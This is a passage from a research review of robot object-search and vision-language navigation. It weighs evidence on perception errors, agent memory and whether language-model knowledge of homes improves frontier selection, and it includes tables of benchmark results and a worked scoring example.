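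Changing the learned policy's inputs, outputs, network and reward made much less difference, and success stayed between 83.4% and 85.2%. The best learned policy succeeded 85.3% of the time, only 1.5 points more than the corner rule with the tuned detector.

Liu and colleagues ran a more direct test in *StopWatch*. They trained the same vision-language model twice on the same kind of demonstrations. One version received images and its own past actions. Before each action, the other version also read a correct description of which objects were in view and how far away the goal was. The table divides 3,000 searches for new categories by outcome. "Near" means within 0.25 m of a valid stopping point.

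| Outcome | Images only | Images and correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 1,569 | 2,679 |
| Came near the goal but stopped elsewhere | 183 | 0 |
| Came near the goal but never stopped | 536 | 139 |
| Stopped without ever coming near the goal | 507 | 0 |
| Ran out of steps without coming near the goal | 205 | 182 |

With correct descriptions, the success rate rose from 52% to 89%. Nearly all of the improvement came from the agent no longer stopping in the wrong place or passing the goal without stopping. Long searches that never came near the goal made up only 205 of the 1,431 failures in the first version (14%), and correct descriptions barely reduced that number.

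A real robot has no source of perfectly correct descriptions, so in the complete system a separate perception model writes them. On the cleaned version of the benchmark, the complete system succeeded in 69.6% of searches for new categories. Success rose to 78.6% when Liu and colleagues corrected only the distances, and only in views where the perception model had correctly reported the goal. It rose to 91.6% when they also corrected the lists of objects.

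They then tried other perception models with the same navigation policy, correcting the distances in the same way each time.

| Perception model | Share of visible goals reported (%) | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, not trained for the task | 83.2 | 66.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 89.7 | 72.9 |
| Liu and colleagues' own model | 77.9 | 78.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 95.9 | 81.4 |

GPT-6 Astra's lead came mostly from small objects, though it took at least nine times as long per step as the paper's own model. Qwen3-VL-4B and GPT-6 Luna reported more goals but also more objects that were absent from the annotations, so reporting more goals did not guarantee success. GPT-6 Astra was used here only to list the objects in view, though it no doubt knows a lot about homes. The policy that decided where to go stayed the same.

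When a single model wrote the description and then chose the action, it succeeded 50.7% of the time, compared with 63.6% for a model that wrote no description. It also reported fewer of the visible goals (70.0%) than the separate perception model. The benefit of descriptions therefore depended on their accuracy.

Most of the complete system's failures are still errors of perception. In 486 of 703 failures, the system misreported whether the goal was in view or how far away it was, and in another 94 it ran out of steps without coming near the goal.

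### Did the agents know where to look?

A policy can be given semantic features and still not use them to decide where to search. Luo and colleagues tested this in SemExp, a modular system that won a 2020 object-search competition. Its trained planner receives a map of the objects found so far and the goal's category. With true object labels, the system succeeded in 56.5% of episodes. It still succeeded in 54.7% when the researchers shuffled the map's object layers, so that beds might appear as toilets, and in 55.0% when they gave the planner the wrong goal. A planner that relied on knowing where objects belong should have done much worse.

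The Stubborn system heads for one corner of its local map until it can find no way through, then tries the next. It ignores objects until the target comes into view. It succeeded in 23.7% of episodes, compared with 17.9% for SemExp, but it also handles detections and collisions better, so its exploration method may not be the main reason for the higher success rate.

SemExp evidently lacked a useful semantic prior, but lacking one does not necessarily cause many failures. The program that generated the StopWatch demonstrations explores every building the same way until the goal comes into view. With true labels to recognise the goal, it succeeded in 96% of the cleaned HM3D-OVON episodes with new categories. In those homes, a systematic search nearly always finds the object within 500 steps, so a prior would mainly shorten the trip. There is more room for improvement in Matterport3D scans,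 where the same program succeeded in 76% of episodes and ran out of steps in 16%.

### What trained agents remember

Critics often say that end-to-end policies have weak contextual awareness, meaning that they fail to retain information about where they have been and how the rooms connect. Researchers can partly test this by training a second, smaller model to predict particular facts from the policy's memory. If its predictions are accurate in buildings that were not in its training data, the memory contains the information, although the policy may not use it.

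*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) trained point-goal agents that sensed only their own position and heading. These agents succeeded in 95.1% of episodes in new buildings, mostly by following walls. Without memory of earlier steps, they almost always failed, and performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps.

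The researchers then copied the memory of agents that had just completed a route into new agents at the starting point. The new agents took shortcuts and left out detours, reaching an SPL of 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first agents. A small network could also draw a rough floor plan from the memory, far more accurately than from the memory of an untrained agent taken along the same path. The agents had learned something like a map, although they had no map-building component and received no reward for making one.

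Two further results limit how far this finding applies to ordinary policies. When an agent had a depth camera, its memory yielded a slightly worse floor plan than an untrained network's on one measure and a better one on another. The researchers suggest that a camera makes easier strategies available, so the agent needs a map less. The blind agents also tended to forget detours. That does little harm on the way to known coordinates, but an agent looking for a sofa needs to remember which rooms it has already searched.

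Training also affects what an agent learns to remember. A blind agent trained in a single building with fixed coordinates memorised the shortest paths. It succeeded in 100% of episodes there and none in a new building.

*What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* (Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues, 2022) examined the memories of agents that searched for objects in single rooms. The researchers could partly predict from the better agent's memory whether the target was visible, whether the space ahead was clear and whether the agent had visited a spot before. Disabling 10 memory units associated with the target made the agent's paths much less efficient, whereas disabling 50 random units had little effect. Disabling units associated with clear space made paths less efficient but slightly raised the success rate. The researchers did not disable the record of visited places, so its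 effect on the agent's behaviour remains untested.

The most realistic evidence comes from *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents* (Janny, Poirier and colleagues, 2025), which analyses 262 runs in which a fast-moving robot had to reach given coordinates in an office building. The researchers could use its memory to reconstruct the free space in a 3 m square around the robot and predict its path a few seconds ahead. Erasing the memory every 30 seconds lowered success from 100% to 85%, and erasing it every 3 seconds lowered success to 75%, because the robot lost its record of where it had been and got stuck.

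Janny and colleagues normally erased the robot's memory once it came within 2 m of the goal. When they left the memory intact, success dropped to 40%, which they link to the robot deciding too early that it had arrived. The robot also always failed on one route where the goal was close in a straight line but required a long detour, so its planning seems to have been reliable only over short distances.

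### Why agents still go in circles

An agent that remembers the few metres around it can still search the same room again. Luo and colleagues attributed 10.8% of SemExp's failures to looping, which also accounted for 14.7% of failures in Ye and colleagues' end-to-end agent. Giving that agent true object labels removed most of its recognition errors, so looping's share of the remaining failures rose to 22.2%. Ye and colleagues link several of their agent's failures to memory lapses.

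*GOAT-Bench* (2024) tests longer-term memory by asking an agent to find a series of targets in the same house. An agent that saw the oven earlier should be able to return to it without searching. Erasing the memory between targets lowered an end-to-end policy's success rate only from 16.8% to 14.9%, and its SPL from 9.4% to 9.0%. The success rate of a modular system that keeps an explicit record of what it has seen fell further, from 26.4% to 21.2%. The end-to-end policy had probably stored little about the house that it could use later.

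The complaint about contextual awareness is therefore partly right. Trained agents are not purely reactive, but they often lack a lasting record of what they have searched. Written notes could supply one, and so can simpler methods that use no knowledge of objects or rooms. Wang and colleagues raised a learned policy's success rate from 83.8% to 85.3%, and its SPL from 43.3% to 47.5%, by adding a rule that discourages it from returning to explored areas. A fixed escape routine for trapped agents raised another policy's success rate from 81.3% to 84.4%.

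### Failures of movement and scoring

Janny and colleagues also isolated the effect of motion. They trained two policies that used the same speed commands, one in a simulator where the robot reaches any commanded speed instantly and the other in a simulator that reproduces the real robot's gradual response. In the real building, the first succeeded in 10% of episodes and the second in 92.5%. In a simulated copy of the building with realistic motion, they succeeded in 25% and 100%, so the difference does not depend on real camera images. Without the second policy for comparison, an observer might have attributed the first policy's failures to a poor understanding of the building.

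Some recorded failures come from the scoring rules rather than the agent. Under HM3D-OVON's official rules, the exploring program from StopWatch succeeds in 72% of episodes with new categories, compared with 96% on the cleaned version. Mismatched object names cause most of that gap. As agents improve, scoring errors make up a growing share of their recorded failures.

### Causes and possible remedies

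The causes below overlap, and their importance varies with the system and the task. "Reasoning" in the last column means using a semantic prior or written reasoning. It does not include receiving better semantic features.

| Cause | Main evidence | Could better reasoning address it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar appearance | Zhang, Tan and Bansal raised success in new buildings from 47.5% to 53.3% by replacing image features with semantic ones. In the six-home study, changing from simulated to real images badly damaged object recognition. | Not directly. The remedy is an input that varies less with appearance. |
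| Recognising the goal and judging its distance | Liu and colleagues raised success from 52% to 89% with correct descriptions. Wang and colleagues traced 68 of 120 failures to misidentified objects. | Only if it corrects perception, for instance by comparing several views. Reasoning from a wrong description is likely to repeat the error. |
| Memory | *Habitat Synthetic Scenes Dataset (HSSD-200)* attributes 33% of failures to poor exploration, often looping. In *GOAT-Bench*, an end-to-end policy lost only 1.9 points when its memory was erased between targets. | Partly. Notes on searched rooms could help, as could a map or a rule against revisiting. |
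| Missing semantic prior | Luo and colleagues gave a trained planner the wrong goal, and success fell by only 1.5 points. | Yes, most directly. Where systematic search already finds nearly every object, the main benefit would be shorter paths. |
| Motion control | Janny and colleagues raised real-world success from 10% to 92.5% by training with realistic motion. | No. The policy needs training or a controller suited to the robot. |
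| Scoring rules and faulty labels | An exploring program succeeded in 96% of episodes under Liu and colleagues' cleaned evaluation and 72% under the official one. | No. The benchmark needs correcting. |

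## What is semantic reasoning claimed to fix, and how would it work?

Proponents of semantic reasoning argue that trained policies fail in new buildings because they have memorised the ones they were trained in, and that a language model can supply knowledge of homes that applies anywhere. Either claim could be true without the other. Semantic reasoning covers several abilities that need separate tests: guessing where to search, recognising unfamiliar object names, keeping track of an instruction, and undoing mistakes.

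### What proponents argue

*CL-CoTNav* (Cai, He and colleagues, 2025) says that end-to-end methods "rely on memorizing spatial patterns rather than employing structured reasoning". It argues that people can find things in an unfamiliar house because they know how rooms and objects usually go together. *Aligning Perception, Reasoning, Modeling and Interaction* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI systems that deal with the physical world, says that early navigators often "learned spurious correlations between inputs and outputs". It argues that language models bring common sense that "dramatically improves navigation precision".

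Semantic reasoning is meant to help a robot decide where to search by using knowledge of how environments are usually arranged. In *From Reactive to Map-Based AI*, Noda and Tanaka (2026) expect a robot looking for a kettle to search near a stove. In *Imaginative World Modeling with Scene Graphs via VLM for Object Navigation*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe an agent looking for a bed that sees stairs on the main floor and infers that the bedroom is upstairs. They write, "Environments are not randomly arranged; they are structured by semantic priors."

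### How good is the evidence for memorising?

Many papers assert the diagnosis without testing it. To support the claim about spurious correlations, Xiang and colleagues cite *Research on Navigation Methods Based on LLMs* (Zhang and Ji, 2025). Zhang and Ji built a system in which a language model calls ready-made functions for path planning and steering, and the simulator supplies a map and the robot's exact position. Their explanation of why traditional indoor navigation generalises poorly concerns Wi-Fi databases, Bluetooth beacons and radio interference, not policies that learn from images.

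Hu and colleagues write that trained methods often generalise poorly, and Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write much the same about reinforcement learning in *Beyond Pixels*. Avan and Sanchez-Riera (2026) write in *OptiSight* that reinforcement learning often transfers badly from simulation to real robots. All three statements come from introductions or literature reviews and include no measurements. They may well be true, but poor results in a new place don't by themselves show that a policy memorised the old one.

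Cai and colleagues do report results for both training scenes and new ones. The table gives their success rates in per cent.

| System | Training scenes | New scenes | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from scratch | 64.1 | 25.3 | 38.8 |
| Habitat-Web (imitates human demonstrations) | 70.8 | 28.2 | 42.6 |
| SSNet (reinforcement learning with object detections) | 67.5 | 31.1 | 36.4 |
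| VLFM (no navigation training) | 71.3 | 35.8 | 35.5 |
| DivScene (trained with written reasoning) | 75.6 | 46.7 | 28.9 |
| Cai and colleagues (trained with written reasoning) | 73.5 | 58.5 | 15.0 |

VLFM's success rate halves even though it never trained in the training scenes and so cannot have memorised them. The new scenes must be harder, or the two evaluations must differ in some other way. If that difference lowers every system's success rate by about as much as VLFM's, memorising explains only about 3 points of the fall for reinforcement learning and 7 points for Habitat-Web. The two systems with written reasoning lose less than VLFM, which may be a benefit of reasoning. But memorising less can't explain all of that advantage, since VLFM had memorised nothing.

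The agent in *VISOR* writes out its reasoning before choosing where to go, and succeeds in 21.7% of HM3D-OVON episodes with seen categories, 19.8% with synonyms and 22.0% with unseen categories. *VISOR* treats this consistency as a sign that reasoning helps generalisation. However, Uni-NaVid, which outputs movements without written reasoning, scores 41.3%, 43.9% and 39.5% in the same comparison. This shows that a policy can cope with new categories without written reasoning, though not that reasoning is useless, because Uni-NaVid is a larger model with far more training data. *VISOR* also takes its steady scores as evidence of robustness to new environments, but all three test sets use the same withheld buildings.

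Experiments that change only what the policy has trained on give better evidence of memorising. *IndustryNav* (2025), a benchmark of simulated warehouses, trained policies by DAgger and PPO on either 18 warehouses or all 24. It then tested every policy on the same new routes in the six warehouses left out of the smaller training set. The policies that had not trained in those six did worse, and harder routes cannot be the reason, since all the policies faced the same ones. Still, even the best policy trained on all 24 succeeded on only 66.7% of routes.

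*BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (2026) reports a more extreme case. In a two-floor house, a policy succeeded in 19 of 20 episodes that began in the area where it had trained, and in none of 20 that began at new locations in the kitchen. In a related test, a robot arm instructed to take the largest item, which was a box of oatmeal, reached for the bag of chips that had been its target in training. These are signs of memorising, although covariate shift could also explain the failures from new starting points. General knowledge of homes would not obviously help a robot that gets lost in the house it trained in.

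Some researchers blame the same failures on something other than a lack of common sense. *What Limits Vision-and-Language Navigation?* (2026) attributes much of the drop in performance on real robots to unstable images and vague instructions, and argues that policies lack "robust spatial grounding and cross-domain priors". Its remedy includes a stereo camera, which helps the policy judge depth.

Language models may share the problem they are meant to fix. Later in their survey, Xiang and colleagues write that most current systems, including leading multimodal language models, rely on matching patterns in huge datasets and can fail badly in unfamiliar configurations. A language model is trained on descriptions of far more homes than any navigation policy encounters, so its patterns should hold more widely, but they can still fail in an unusual house.

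### Four claims to test separately

The most direct claim is that a language model makes better guesses about where to search. Researchers could test this by replacing the model's scores for each area with random ones while keeping the map, object detector and path planner the same. Shorter searches with the real scores would support the claim. Researchers could also ask the model about the wrong object. If the robot finds the sofa just as quickly when the model is told the target is a toilet, as happened with SemExp's trained planner, then knowledge of where sofas belong isn't helping.

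Language models might also help with unfamiliar object names. Cai and colleagues suggest that an agent trained to find chairs should be able to infer where a stool is likely to be. But the agent must also know what a stool looks like. Starting it with a stool in view would test recognition alone. If the language model improves results in that test, it should then be compared with an ordinary detector that knows the word "stool". If the detector improves results equally, that would be evidence against the need for reasoning. Adding a detector did remove nearly all of DAgRL's gap between seen and unseen categories.

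An agent following instructions has to know which steps it has completed. *Progress-Think* (2025) trains a model to reason about its progress by matching the route travelled so far with part of the instruction, without reasoning text from an outside source. Fewer skipped steps and fewer early stops would support this approach. Researchers could also give the agent a false progress estimate, such as that it has passed the bathroom when it hasn't. If its behavior doesn't change, it isn't using the estimate. If a number for the fraction completed works equally well, the benefit comes from tracking progress, not from describing it in words.

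The last claim is that reasoning helps an agent notice and undo its mistakes. *LERR-Nav* (2026) argues from an analysis of failed episodes that navigation "requires more than selecting the next promising waypoint". It trains a high-level policy to decide when to explore, recover or draw on memory. Avan and Sanchez-Riera's system consults its vision-language model again if it loses sight of the target or its planned path becomes invalid.

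However, agents may not need to reason in words to recover from mistakes. *Trajectory-Diversity-Driven Robust Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) proposes teaching recovery through reinforcement learning on varied routes, including failed ones. Researchers could compare the two approaches by turning each agent the wrong way partway through a route and counting how often it gets back on course. The reasoning agent would need to recover more often than an agent with as much recovery practice but no written reasoning.

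In all four tests, both versions should start from the same pretrained model and train on the same routes. Otherwise, the reasoning version may do better only because it has a larger model or better image features. In one such comparison by Cai and colleagues, the model succeeded in 24.3% of episodes when it learned only the demonstrators' actions, and in 52.9% when it also learned to answer questions about objects, rooms and where to go next. Those questions cover both recognition and likely locations, so the gain doesn't show which of the two helped.

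### How much can a good guess save?

Suppose a robot is looking for a microwave in one of six rooms, and each room takes equally long to search. Without any idea where to look, it searches 3.5 rooms on average. A language model might instead give the rooms probabilities of 0.5 (kitchen), 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. If $q_k$ is the true probability that the microwave is in the $k$-th room searched, the average number of rooms searched is

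$$\sum_{k=1}^{6} k\,q_k .$$

If the model's probabilities are correct and the robot searches rooms from most to least likely, it searches 2.15 rooms on average. If the house has the reverse pattern, the same order takes an average of 4.85 rooms, which is worse than searching at random.

Now suppose the robot has time for only $m$ rooms, and its detector recognises the microwave with probability $d$ when it searches the right one. It succeeds with probability

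$$d\,\sum_{k=1}^{m} q_k .$$

The table compares the three cases, assuming that the robot searches each room at most once and never mistakes another object for the microwave.

| | No prior | Correct prior | Reversed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of rooms searched, perfect detector | 3.5 | 2.15 | 4.85 |
| Success with time for three rooms, perfect detector | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Success with time for three rooms, 70% detector | 35% | 56% | 14% |
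| Success with time for all six rooms, perfect detector | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Success with time for all six rooms, 70% detector | 70% | 70% | 70% |

A prior mainly shortens the search. It raises the success rate only when time is short, and the gain is smaller when recognition is poor. With time to search three rooms, a correct prior adds 30 percentage points with a perfect detector but 21 with the weaker one. With time for all six rooms, the search order doesn't affect the success rate, and only a better detector raises it.

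SPL would still improve in that case. Suppose the robot's path length is proportional to the number of rooms it searches, and the shortest path is the length needed to search one room. With a perfect detector and time for all six rooms, the correct prior raises SPL from 41% to 68%, while the success rate stays at 100%. Object search on HM3D-OVON is closer to this case than to the three-room one, because Liu and colleagues' exploring program nearly always succeeded there without any prior.

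The prior can be wrong about some houses and still help. If some houses follow the expected pattern and the rest exactly reverse it, the robot saves time on average as long as more than half follow it. Few real houses are likely to reverse the pattern exactly, so even a rough prior should help.

Real rooms aren't equally far away, however. Suppose the likeliest room has a 0.5 probability of containing the target but takes 60 seconds to reach and search, while a nearby room has a probability of 0.2 and takes 10 seconds. Trying the likelier room first takes an average of $60 + 0.5 \times 10 = 65$ seconds for the two rooms. Trying the nearby one first takes $10 + 0.8 \times 60 = 58$ seconds. The robot therefore needs to combine the language model's estimates with distances from a map.

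A navigation system also needs a fallback for when its semantic guess is weak. Hu and colleagues' system follows a semantic clue only if its score exceeds a set threshold, and otherwise heads for the frontier that would reveal the most unexplored space. The threshold filters out low-scoring guesses, but the system can still follow a wrong guess that scores high.

### Are language-model navigators reactive too?

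Noda and Tanaka extend the usual criticism of learned policies to navigators based on language models. They argue that most of these are also "reactive", choosing each action from the current view and returning to places they have already searched. For example, a language model may correctly associate kettles with stoves but still send the robot back to a kitchen where it has already found no kettle.

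Part of the reason is that standard vision-language models are what Tang and colleagues call "stateless", meaning they treat each moment in isolation. Anything the model should remember has to be included in its input again at the next decision, whereas recurrent policies carry their memory forward automatically.

The agent in *VISOR* sees a map of its path but keeps no record of earlier images or reasoning. The paper describes how it can correctly head for the target, get too close to recognise it, and then turn away because it has no memory of having seen the target a moment before.

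According to *SkillNav* (2026), the usual approach is to add past observations, actions or subgoals to the text that the model receives at each decision. As this text grows during the journey, each decision takes more computation and the model's attention is drawn away from the current view. Other systems store their observations as a graph of objects or places, then convert it back into text for the model. *SkillNav* instead records the agent's past behaviour directly on the map used to choose where it goes next, so the language model never has to read it.

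*SpaceVLN* (2026) makes the narrower criticism that many systems have only a "linear" memory and analyse little of the 3D layout, so they easily get lost. For example, the list "hallway, bedroom, hallway, kitchen" doesn't show that the next door leads back to the bedroom. *ReMemNav* (2026) addresses this by storing the agent's coordinates with a written description of each place. The system uses the coordinates, not the language model, to detect when the model's chosen direction leads somewhere the agent has already been. It then retrieves the old description and prompts the model to reconsider.

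Noda and Tanaka tested their alternative in 20 simulated scenes, covering kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms. It succeeded in 85% of searches, compared with 40% for a language model that saw only the current view. But their system had a specially trained language model and a route optimiser as well as a map, so memory may account for only part of the 45-point difference.

*VLingNav* (2026) isolates the effect of memory better by changing what one system can remember. With both past visual features and written notes, the system succeeded in 50.1% of object searches. With neither, it succeeded in 15.4% and often went in circles or returned to dead ends. It succeeded in 45.2% with visual memory alone and 18.8% with written notes alone. Adding notes therefore raised the success rate by about 5 percentage points when the system had visual memory and about 3 when it did not.

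## Does a language model's knowledge of homes improve the search for objects?

A language model's knowledge of homes seems to help a robot find objects, but it usually raises the success rate by only a few percentage points. In an early comparison with perfect object recognition, the gain was almost 8 points. In recent comparisons it was 1 to 3 points, and in one of these a simple distance rule did at least as well as the language and vision modules it replaced.

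### How a language model ranks frontiers

In most of these systems, the language model doesn't steer the robot. It only helps to choose which frontier to explore next. Shah, Equi and colleagues (2023), in *Navigation with Large Language Models*, describe a typical example called Language Frontier Guide (LFG). In simulation it works as follows:

1. The program adds the latest depth readings and object labels to an overhead map.
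2. If the goal object is on the map, the robot goes to it.
3. Otherwise, the program finds the frontiers and groups nearby objects into clusters, using a distance threshold of 6 m, about the size of one section of a house.
4. It gives the language model a list of the objects in each cluster. It asks ten times which cluster is most likely to lead to the goal, and ten times which is least likely.
5. It combines these votes with distance to score every frontier, and the robot heads for the best one.
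6. After each step, it updates the map and repeats the process.

Let $P(c)$ be the share of the ten "most likely" votes that go to cluster $c$, and $N(c)$ its share of the "least likely" votes. For a frontier $f$ at distance $d(f)$ from the robot, whose nearest cluster is $c$, the score is

$$h(f) = 300\,P(c) - 150\,N(c) - d(f).$$

If no cluster is within 2 m of the frontier, the votes don't count and the score is $-d(f)$. Without any votes, the robot always goes to the nearest frontier, which is plain frontier exploration.

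Suppose the robot is looking for a microwave and measures distance in map squares 5 cm wide. One frontier is 2 m away (40 squares), next to a bed and a dresser. Another is 8 m away (160 squares), next to a dining table. A third is 4 m away (80 squares) in a bare hallway. The dining table gets nine of the "most likely" votes and one of the "least likely" votes, and the bed gets the rest. The scores are

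$$\begin{aligned}
\text{bedroom:}\quad & 300(0.1) - 150(0.9) - 40 = -145\\
\text{dining table:}\quad & 300(0.9) - 150(0.1) - 160 = 95\\
\text{hallway:}\quad & -80
\end{aligned}$$

The robot therefore walks past the bedroom to the dining table, whereas plain exploration would have started with the bedroom. The influence of distance depends heavily on the unit used. With 5 cm squares, ten favourable votes offset a 15 m walk. If the program measured distance in metres, they would offset 300 m, and distance would hardly affect the choice.

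Shah and colleagues added the "least likely" question because the "most likely" votes carry little information when the model isn't confident about any cluster. The model also writes a justification before each answer. The program ignores it, but asking for one makes the votes more consistent.

Other systems use the same idea differently. ESC treats the language model's predictions as soft constraints, which other evidence can outweigh. L3MVN, as Shah and colleagues describe it, uses the probabilities that a small language model, GPT-2, assigns to text instead of polling a larger one. VLFM needs no list of objects, because a vision-language model scores how well the camera's view towards each frontier matches a text about the goal. InstructNav's language model writes a plan of actions and landmarks and revises it as the robot moves, while a vision-language model judges which direction looks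 promising.

### The early evidence for common sense

In 2023, Shah and colleagues compared LFG with plain frontier exploration and with several altered versions of LFG. All searches took place in HM3D, the collection of scanned buildings on which HM3D-OVON is based. The map-based systems received the true label of every object. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| How the system chose a frontier | Success rate |
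|---|---|
| Language model's choice alone, ignoring distance | 54.4 |
| Nearest frontier, no language model | 61.1 |
| L3MVN | 62.4 |
| LFG with random scores | 61.1 |
| LFG with the model's text probabilities instead of votes | 60.4 |
| LFG without written justifications | 62.3 |
| LFG without the "least likely" question | 64.2 |
| LFG | 68.9 |

The entire 7.8-point gain disappeared when the scores were random, so the content of the votes seems to matter. How a system extracts the model's knowledge seems to matter just as much. L3MVN and two of the altered versions scored within 1.3 points of plain exploration, and when the language model chose alone, the robot did worse than plain exploration.

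The gain is less certain than it looks in the table. Shah and colleagues ran ten episodes per building, so if they used all 20 validation buildings, the 7.8-point gain amounts to about 16 episodes out of 200. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would typically vary by chance, is almost 5 points if the two sets of results are independent.

SPL rose only from 34.0% to 36.0%, even though a prior should mainly shorten the search when there is plenty of time. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives the average path efficiency of successful searches, which fell slightly, from 0.56 to 0.52. This may be because LFG succeeded in some longer searches that plain exploration could not finish within 500 steps, and those would involve more detours.

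Recognizing objects correctly probably makes a bigger difference than the language model's prior knowledge of homes. *AERR-Nav* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists L3MVN's published success rate on HM3D as 50.4%. When Shah and colleagues tested L3MVN with true object labels, its success rate was 62.4%. The episodes weren't identical, but the 12-point difference is much larger than the 1.3 points by which L3MVN beat plain exploration.

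Shah and colleagues also tested LFG on a real robot in a cafeteria and an apartment building. Plain exploration ran out of time there under a limit of 30 minutes per search. LFG did 16% better than a system that let the language model choose alone. In the six homes where Gervet and colleagues tested plain exploration, however, it succeeded in 80% of searches.

### Replacing the language model with a distance rule

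Aghaei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Engineering Outruns Intelligence*, asked how much of InstructNav's success came from language. In the paper's first version, published in July 2025, they removed three parts of InstructNav: the planning prompt, the vision-language model's judgement of directions, and the object detector, GLEE. They replaced these with a rule that scores frontiers by distance. On the full HM3D validation set, the success rate rose from 58.0% to 61.1% and SPL from 20.9% to 36.0%.

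The 3.1-point rise in success is modest. Huang and colleagues report that this validation set has 2,000 episodes, so the rise is about 62 episodes, or two standard errors if the two sets of results are independent. The real uncertainty is larger because the episodes come from only 20 buildings. The rise in SPL is much harder to attribute to chance. In successful searches, InstructNav, which consults large models about where to go, took much longer routes than the distance rule, which mostly goes to nearby frontiers. Their average path efficiencies were 0.36 and 0.59, respectively.

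Aghaei and colleagues then added a small amount of language back by having GPT-4.1 vote on the frontiers, much as in LFG, and using its votes to adjust the distance scores. On 200 episodes, the success rate rose from 57.5% to 59.5%, or from 115 successes to 119. If the two rates are treated as coming from independent samples, the 2-point difference has a standard error of 4.9 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 12.

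Running both versions on the same episodes makes the comparison more precise, but the evidence is still weak. At best, the votes turned four failed searches into successes and made no successful search fail. If each change were equally likely to help or harm, all four would go the same way one time in eight. If the votes instead fixed 17 searches and made 13 fail, the evidence would be even weaker. The result is compatible with a useful prior, but doesn't show that the prior is useful.

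The comparison with InstructNav is also complicated by differences in how the systems recognised the goal. InstructNav's 58.0% comes from its own paper, where it relied on GLEE. The July version doesn't specify what recognised the goal after GLEE was removed, but the version with GPT-4.1 votes used true object labels. If the distance rule also used true labels, better recognition could explain its higher success rate. The distance rule's 61.1% matches the rate that Shah and colleagues reported for plain frontier exploration with true labels, though this may be a coincidence.

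The revised paper of September 2025 addresses this by controlling for object detection when it compares the systems, and it adds Matterport3D as a second collection. Under these conditions, the distance rule matches or exceeds InstructNav in both collections, runs faster, and makes no calls to an outside model. The version with votes has comparable accuracy. This claim is weaker than the original headline but better supported. If the distance rule does as well with equal detection, InstructNav's elaborate use of language adds little to its success.

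The study also shows why a system's own ablations may overstate how much its language model helps. InstructNav's developers had removed one module at a time and missed the improvement, which appeared only when Aghaei and colleagues removed all three together. If removing a language model lowers a system's score, the rest of that system depends on it, but a simpler system designed without one might do equally well.

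### Consulting the model only at doorways

AERR-Nav, built by Huang and colleagues, uses a language model more sparingly. Most of the time it scores frontiers with a formula that combines how closely a frontier is associated with the goal, how near it is, and how much exploring it should reduce uncertainty about the goal's location. When the robot detects a doorframe, the system also sends the camera image, the map, and descriptions of the visible rooms to GPT-4o, a multimodal model, which judges whether a frontier is worth exploring. In one search for a sofa, GPT-4o ruled out a bathroom and a dressing room and sent the robot down the hallway. A rival system, ASCENT, explored both rooms first.

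Huang and colleagues tested the system with and without these consultations. They kept the weights of the two quantities fixed in one pair of tests and changed them during the search in the other, so that reducing uncertainty mattered more at the beginning. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Collection | Weights | Without consultations | With consultations |
|---|---|---|---|
| HM3D | Fixed | 68.5 | 69.8 |
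| HM3D | Changing | 69.3 | 72.3 |
| Matterport3D | Fixed | 43.3 | 45.4 |
| Matterport3D | Changing | 45.9 | 47.9 |

The consultations improved all four results by 1.3 to 3.0 points and raised SPL by 0.8 to 1.8 points. The largest gain is about 60 episodes out of 2,000, or two standard errors if the two sets of results are independent. The Matterport3D gains, over 2,195 episodes, are smaller than two standard errors. The consistent improvement is encouraging, but the four results share episodes and most of their code, so they aren't independent confirmations. The consultations most likely provide a small benefit.

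This test measures only what further reasoning at doorways adds, because the versions without consultations already had a semantic prior. For each goal, the multimodal model supplies a list of related things, such as a bathtub or sink for a toilet. A second model then scores each frontier by how well its image matches that list. When Huang and colleagues used only the value score, the success rate was 67.2% on HM3D and 41.1% on Matterport3D. With only the uncertainty score, it was 66.8% and 41.8%. The uncertainty score also draws on the image matches, so none of these versions relies on geometry alone.

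Much of AERR-Nav's lead over earlier systems comes from using stairs. VLFM succeeded in 64.6% of searches when the object was on the robot's starting floor and 0.4% when it was on another. ASCENT's rates were 72.6% and 33.3%, and AERR-Nav's were 75.8% and 62.5%. Once AERR-Nav has explored a floor, GPT-4o checks saved images of doorways and open areas for a missed object or a staircase. Without this check, the overall success rate on HM3D falls from 72.3% to 70.1%. A language model may therefore help as much by spotting a staircase as by predicting which room contains the object.

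These figures are also inconsistent. The results for VLFM and ASCENT imply that about 18% of the goals were on another floor. Weighted by that share, AERR-Nav's two rates average 73.4%, but the paper reports 72.3%. The difference of about 1 point is nearly as large as the smallest gain from the consultations, so a gain of that size is weak evidence.

Huang and colleagues conclude that systems should use the multimodal model "in moderation". *LERR-Nav* gives the same advice, arguing that relying heavily on a language model's scores often makes exploration inefficient.

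### Searching without a language model

*R2F* (Argenziano, Marcelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a search system without a language model. The robot's depth readings stop at 3.5 m, but its colour camera sees farther. R2F takes image features from the distant parts of the view and attaches them to the frontier in that direction. The features come from a network that represents images and words in the same numerical form, so the program can directly measure how well each frontier matches a word such as "sink". The robot goes to the frontier that matches best, or to the nearest one if none has distant features attached.

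In 60 searches for object categories in HM3D, R2F succeeded 47 times (78.3%), and VLN-Game, which repeatedly consults a vision-language model, succeeded 46 times (76.7%). R2F had a clearer advantage in speed, averaging 33 seconds per search compared with 122 for VLN-Game.

R2F also had a higher success rate than VLFM, 78.3% to 40.0%, but this comparison may be unfair to VLFM, whose published success rate on HM3D is 52.5%. The test made movement easier than it would be on a real robot, because the path planner used the simulator's map of where the robot could go.

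Knowledge of homes may still help R2F. A network trained on captioned pictures may have learned that sinks appear in views of kitchens, so a distant kitchen counter could attract the robot before any sink is visible. The results suggest that a robot can use such associations without a language model reasoning about them during the search.

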